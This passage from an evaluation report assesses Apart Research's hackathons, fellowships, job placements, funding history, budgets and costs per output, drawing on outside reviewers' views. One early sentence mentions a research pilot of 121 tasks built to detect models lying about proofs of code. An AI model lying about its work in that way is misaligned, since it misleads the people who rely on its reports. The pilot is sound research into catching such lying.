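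The projects from May 2026 on Apart Research's research page are similar. One team tried to work out what programs written in C were supposed to do, and reported that its prototype couldn't narrow the search enough. Another built 121 tasks to catch models lying about mathematical proofs of computer code and tried them on two versions of one model family, both of which reported their results honestly. Such a pilot can show that a method is worth trying on more models, but it isn't a finding about models in general.

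Sometimes another organisation can use the pilots directly. A Sprint with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, produced 21 projects. According to Apart Research, these led to two NeurIPS workshop papers and two contributions to the foundation's report on the risks of many AI systems acting together. In a published comment, Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, said the event ran smoothly and drew more people than expected, but didn't address the quality of the research.

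### What happens to the participants

On the first day of the 2026 Global South Sprint, 33 people came to the Bogotá hub, and 25 of them submitted a report. The organiser says most had never done AI safety research before. Of the 13 people who answered a survey beforehand, two had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about it.

The 76% completion rate counts only the people who turned up. Measured against Bogotá's 179 applicants, the rate is 14%. Bogotá also did unusually well, with six of its 11 reports ranked in the top fifth of the whole Sprint. The other 16 hubs together had 24 of their 118 reports in the top fifth, almost exactly what chance would give, and New Delhi, the largest, had two of 21. A donor shouldn't expect Bogotá's results from every hub. The rankings also compare teams only with each other, so they can't show how good the best reports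 were in absolute terms.

Only 16 of the people at the hub answered Apart's survey afterwards, and nine answered a shorter one about the hub. The published comments are positive. One person had become interested in an unexpected topic, and another praised the organisers for creating a safe and stimulating space. People who enjoyed the weekend may have been more likely to reply, and the comments were written too soon afterwards to show whether anyone stayed in the field.

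Apart's older survey figures have the same weakness. In its appeal at the start of 2024, Apart reported that participants estimated Sprints had moved them 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety, and that 80% thought the weekend at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Apart did not say how many people responded, and participants' enthusiasm at the end of a weekend may fade before they next apply for a job.

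Job placements are better evidence. Apart counted 26 placements in spring 2025 and 30 that November, at more than 20 organisations. Its list in the forum thread includes METR, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and four positions at Martian, a company that was building an interpretability team. Some entries, such as AIforAnimals, are further from AI safety research. Thirty placements are 0.6% of 5,000 participants or 29% of 105 fellows, but Apart's count doesn't separate fellows from people who attended only a Sprint, so neither rate is quite right. The total may also be too low. JaimeRV says Apart kept limited data on people at local sites, and that organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had reported several more career changes.

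Sami Jawhar's case is the easiest for outsiders to check. Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, took part in a hackathon that Apart ran with METR in March 2024 and later joined METR's technical staff. The DarkBench paper confirms the affiliation. Apart says Jawhar got the job "largely because of our event", which is plausible because METR used its work with Apart partly to recruit. But someone with that background might have joined METR anyway, perhaps a year later.

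Several alumni have made stronger claims for Apart. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years of career progress. Zainab Ali Majid, who moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security, traces all of that later work in AI security to Apart. These statements are some evidence, since alumni know their own careers best, but Apart chose which stories to tell, and nobody can observe the careers these alumni would have had without it.

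The programmes' effect is harder to judge because Apart gives the most help to people who have already produced some of the best work. They would probably do better than average even if the Studio and Fellowship taught them nothing. Many also go on to other programmes, including MATS and ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. If a participant then gets a job, each programme could reasonably count them as a success.

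In the appeal by JaimeRV, Apart answers that finding these people is part of the service. On this view, a Sprint can be valuable without teaching much if it brings an unknown engineer to an employer's attention. In the forum thread, Apart's representative also disputed that it mainly serves undergraduates, and said that about 30% to 40% of Sprint participants are mid-career technical people. Experienced people may need less training and may already have had more ways into the field.

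Apart could test how much the later stages add. It has judges' scores for every Sprint, and since those scores are noisy, the projects just above and just below the cutoff for the Studio should be of similar quality. Apart could follow both groups for two years and compare how many people publish or work in AI safety. It would have to track the people it turned down as carefully as those it accepted. Only 45 people had entered the Studio by November 2025, so one year's data would not be enough to show much, but a useful comparison is becoming possible now that a single Sprint in 2026 has drawn more than 200 entries.

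## Apart's budget, its other funders and the case for and against funding it

SFF was probably Apart's largest funder in the year to mid-2025, but Apart was growing so fast that the $294,000 grant would cover only 31% of its 2025 budget of $954,800. At the budgeted rate of about $79,600 a month, the grant would last 3.7 months.

### Where the money came from

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
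| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $95,000 (reported) | starting the organisation |
| Open Philanthropy | 2022 | $130,050 | four hackathons |
| Manifund donors | around early 2024 | $17,700 | general |
| ACX Grants | early 2024 | $59,000 | general |
| SFF | 2024 | $294,000 | general |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2025 | $161,280 | monthly hackathons |
| Manifund donors | 2025 | about $131,000 (reported) | general |

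These sums come to about $888,000 over three years, less than Apart budgeted for 2025 alone. The FTX entry is the least certain, because the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed in November 2022 and the fund left some of its promised grants unpaid.

The list is also incomplete. In an early version of its appeal, Apart Research (2025) named the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Foresight Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as supporters but gave no amounts. By the start of 2024, partners had also paid for individual projects, usually between $1,000 and $20,000 each.

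According to the same version of the appeal, Apart raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months from SFF, Open Philanthropy and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. If the SFF grant and the January 2025 grant both fell entirely within that period, they accounted for $455,000 of the total, and SFF alone provided 43%.

SFF's money was also more flexible than Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave its 2022 and 2025 funding to Apart Research for hackathons. In the forum thread *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart's representative said that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to find, but that support for the whole organisation depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF. So the SFF grant probably paid for work that few others would fund, such as project management and administration.

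Longterm Wiki's *Grant 8VuuKW2qgl* (2026) lists Esben Kran, Apart's co-founder, as the recipient of the ACX grant. ACX Grants is the programme of Scott Alexander, who was later one of the six Main Track Recommenders in SFF's 2024 round. He had therefore probably come across Apart before that round, though this doesn't show that he backed it again.

### The 2025 appeal

In its first public appeal, around the start of 2024, Apart Research asked for $164,000 to keep going for six months and another $84,000 to grow. Manifund lists $17,700 raised, enough to pay for just under three weeks of the existing work.

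By 2025 Apart was asking for almost three times as much per year just to continue. Its new appeal, "Keep Apart Research Going", warned that its funding would run out in June. Apart Research broke the 12-month budget down as follows:

| | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight full-time staff | $691,200 | 73% |
| Programme costs, including $102,000 for travel | $156,000 | 16% |
| Overheads, including $47,600 for Ashgro | $107,600 | 11% |

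Apart's staff grew, and the cost per person also rose. In the first appeal, two extra staff for six months cost $44,000, which is $44,000 per person per year. In 2025, the cost per person was $86,400 per year. Apart may have been hiring more senior people, or it may have paid low salaries at first because it had to.

How long the SFF grant would last therefore depends heavily on the date. At the spending rate in the first appeal, it would have paid for almost 11 months. Apart's representative said its budget had grown by no more than 50% since the previous year, which would put the 2024 budget at $637,000 or more. At that rate, the grant would have lasted 5.5 months or less. Ashgro's fee was about 5% of the 2025 budget. If Ashgro charged the same rate on the SFF grant, it kept about $14,700.

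The forum thread began when a donor, who had given Apart about $300 the previous December, asked why it had no cash reserve and whether it had expanded too fast. Apart's representative answered that LTFF had turned down an application Apart had been confident about. The representative said the application was the second-highest-rated of those handled by Apart's contact at LTFF, and that LTFF rejected it only because it was too large for a fund that was short of money. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped. When a commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, the representative said it had not pulled any funding and that its smaller grants had been "pivotal".

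The representative also acknowledged that Apart had made mistakes. It had planned its growth by assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, had relied too much on past success to predict grant decisions, and had spent too little time with funders in San Francisco and London. The donor was therefore largely right to suspect that Apart had taken on costs before it had the income to cover them. SFF's grant may have contributed to the problem, since it was part of the rise in funding that Apart expected to continue.

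Apart's representative argued that people should not read too much into funders' lack of enthusiasm, and pointed to the investors who passed on Airbnb and Amazon. This argument is weak because most ideas that investors reject do fail and are forgotten. The representative made a better point, which was that Apart could often answer funders' doubts but heard about them only after the decision.

Donations started slowly. The early version of the appeal shows ten people offering between $10 and $60 each, for a total of $346. Manifund would pay out nothing unless the total reached $10,000. One of the ten was Jord Nguyen, the Sprint winner who became a joint lead author of DarkBench.

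Comments on the fundraiser were warm. One supporter on Manifund called Apart the most accessible AI safety research group they had encountered, and said its mentoring had contributed more to their development than anything else. Lupi valued it for bringing in people from outside the richest institutions. Segerie, who heads CeSIA and had organised several hackathons, wrote that Apart had been useful for trying out ideas quickly, and pledged $10. These people know Apart's work first-hand, but people who got little from a Sprint had less reason to comment.

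The reported final total of about $131,000 was 14% of the goal. Apart had said that $120,000 would preserve its position in the field but still mean cutting staff and all programmes, and that it needed $238,700 to run its research and events for three months. It nevertheless ran five more hackathons by November 2025. Some money probably came from elsewhere, and Apart had also shrunk to about four full-time staff by then, half the number in the budget.

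Kran became chairman of Apart's board and interim chief executive while looking for a successor, and was also building Seldon, a for-profit AI security company. Apart told a supporter named Austin that Seldon was a "sister organization" with a separate scope, and that the changes would let Apart run Sprints more often. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey has since taken over as chief executive.

In its November 2025 appeal, Apart Research asked for money to expand, including about $90,000 for another research project manager and $100,000 for an engineer, and no longer warned of closure. By October 2026 it listed eight staff again. At the 2025 budget's rate, their pay would come to about $690,000 a year, so Apart has presumably found substantial new income. Whether that income comes from general donors or from paid evaluation work matters to anyone deciding if Apart needs another general grant.

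### What a Sprint, a fellow or a paper costs

Apart has told donors several times what their money would buy. The first column below comes from one of its posts, from around late 2024.

| | Late 2024 | 2025 appeal | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sprint | not given | $16,700 | $12,500 |
| One Sprint participant | from $30 | $67 | $42 or less |
| One Studio place | not given | not given | $1,000 |
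| One fellow | $3,000 in direct costs | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| One peer-reviewed paper | not given | $25,000 | not given |

The price of a Sprint looks about right. If Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant was for 12 monthly hackathons, it paid $13,440 for each, down from about $32,500 in 2022. Apart therefore seems to run them much more cheaply now.

The cost per paper is harder to estimate, because the $680,000 that Apart raised covers one year and its total of 22 papers covers more than two. However, the 2025 appeal gives a budget of $954,800 and a target of 10 to 15 new peer-reviewed papers, both for the same 12 months. The table below divides the whole budget by the number of papers under three definitions. The first row assumes that Apart posts two papers for each one accepted, as in 2023. The last row assumes that 40% of acceptances are at main conferences, as in Apart's late-2024 count of six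 main-conference papers and nine workshop acceptances.

| What counts as a paper | Papers in the year | Budget per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Any paper, accepted or not | 20 to 30 | $32,000 to $48,000 |
| Peer-reviewed, including workshops | 10 to 15 | $64,000 to $95,000 |
| Main conferences only | 4 to 6 | $159,000 to $239,000 |

These are planned costs, since Apart never raised the full budget on Manifund. They're also too high for the papers alone, because the same money was supposed to pay for the Sprints and training people. At $25,000 each, 10 to 15 papers would account for 26% to 39% of the budget, which is plausible. But a donor who expects $25,000 to produce one more paper is assuming that somebody else pays for most of the organisation.

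Apart planned to support at least 30 fellows at a time for three to six months each, or 60 to 120 places a year. Dividing the total budget by the number of places gives $8,000 to $16,000 per place, compared with the quoted $5,000.

### Is it a good use of money?

Apart's main argument is that it finds people whom other funders would miss. A reviewer of the first appeal asked whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient. Apart replied that its Sprints bring it into contact with a great many people, some of them talented but not obvious candidates for a grant. This seems right to the extent that a grantmaker sees only the people who apply.

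Apart's Sprints are cheap enough that they don't need to succeed often. If one Sprint in two brings in a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, then at Apart's November 2025 prices it costs $25,000 to find that person and $6,000 to take them through the Studio and Fellowship, or $31,000 in total. If it takes ten Sprints, the total is $131,000, and some other way of recruiting might well be better. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and most of the disagreement about Apart is over how many Sprints it takes to find one such researcher.

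The reviewer raised this problem too, noting that a fellow who gets a position at Oxford might have got something just as good without Apart. Apart answered that a first-author paper is often critical for a research career, and that fellows had spent most of their job interviews discussing their Apart project. It conceded that evidence that fellows couldn't have produced the paper elsewhere was "harder to come by" and relied on what they believed. The interviews are decent evidence that the project was useful, but a different programme might have led to a similar project.

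The most informative outside assessment is by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was a Recommender on SFF's Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) was confident that Apart ran hackathons well but doubted whether AI safety benefits from them. He asked whether the hackathons were "doing good counterfactual work" or whether they "flood the zone with more variations on the same ideas". He gave Apart his lowest confidence rating, but called even that "high praise" because most applicants did not make his list.

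Mowshowitz also wrote that hackathons were Apart's "central pitch at SFF", and that Apart had told him it was more focused on programmes like MATS. If he read the application correctly, the Recommenders were mainly evaluating the Sprints. Apart's correction weakens his criticism somewhat, because his doubts were about the hackathons and he said little about the Fellowship.

The Freedom Track recommended nothing for Apart in 2024, so Apart received none of the money Mowshowitz directed there. This is weak evidence about Apart in particular, because he had decided to give low priority to all talent development. He saw a lot of good direct work to fund and expected others to support training. He asked why the field needed more "talent funnels" when so many good organisations already lacked money, and thought the real shortage was of leaders and managers.

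A year later, in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) repeated his doubts about hackathons and said he was "not excited" but could see Apart suiting another donor. He had become less sceptical of training in general, because he thought AI companies might hire every strong safety candidate they could find and their employees would soon have much more money to donate. But he also worried that training programmes could supply these companies with people who make AI more capable. That is a reasonable concern about Apart, which counts jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its successes.

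He raised Apart's funding need from "Medium" to "High", which by his definition means it could probably use more than $2 million. That seems too high, since $2 million is more than twice the largest annual budget Apart had published.

Even a donor who wants to fund training has alternatives to Apart. Mowshowitz gave MATS medium confidence and AI Safety Camp high confidence, and said he would start with AI Safety Camp. AI Safety Camp quoted this in its own appeal and offered donors a one-to-one match from SFF until March 2026. Apart says it complements such programmes by being remote and part-time. This distinguishes it more from MATS than from AI Safety Camp, which is also part-time.

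More money wouldn't automatically solve the shortage of mentors either. In the first appeal, Apart asked for $10,000 for 200 hours of senior mentoring for 30 fellows, which is less than seven hours each over six months. Relying on project managers lets Apart start work on new topics before many experts exist, but a project manager can't always tell a fellow that their research question is bad.

Apart argues that growth will lower the cost of each place, and says its hackathons could take two to three times as many people at little extra cost. This is believable for sign-ups, but the later stages need more staff. Apart currently spends an average of $5,000 per fellow, so a new $90,000 project manager would have to make room for 18 more fellows a year just to match that average.
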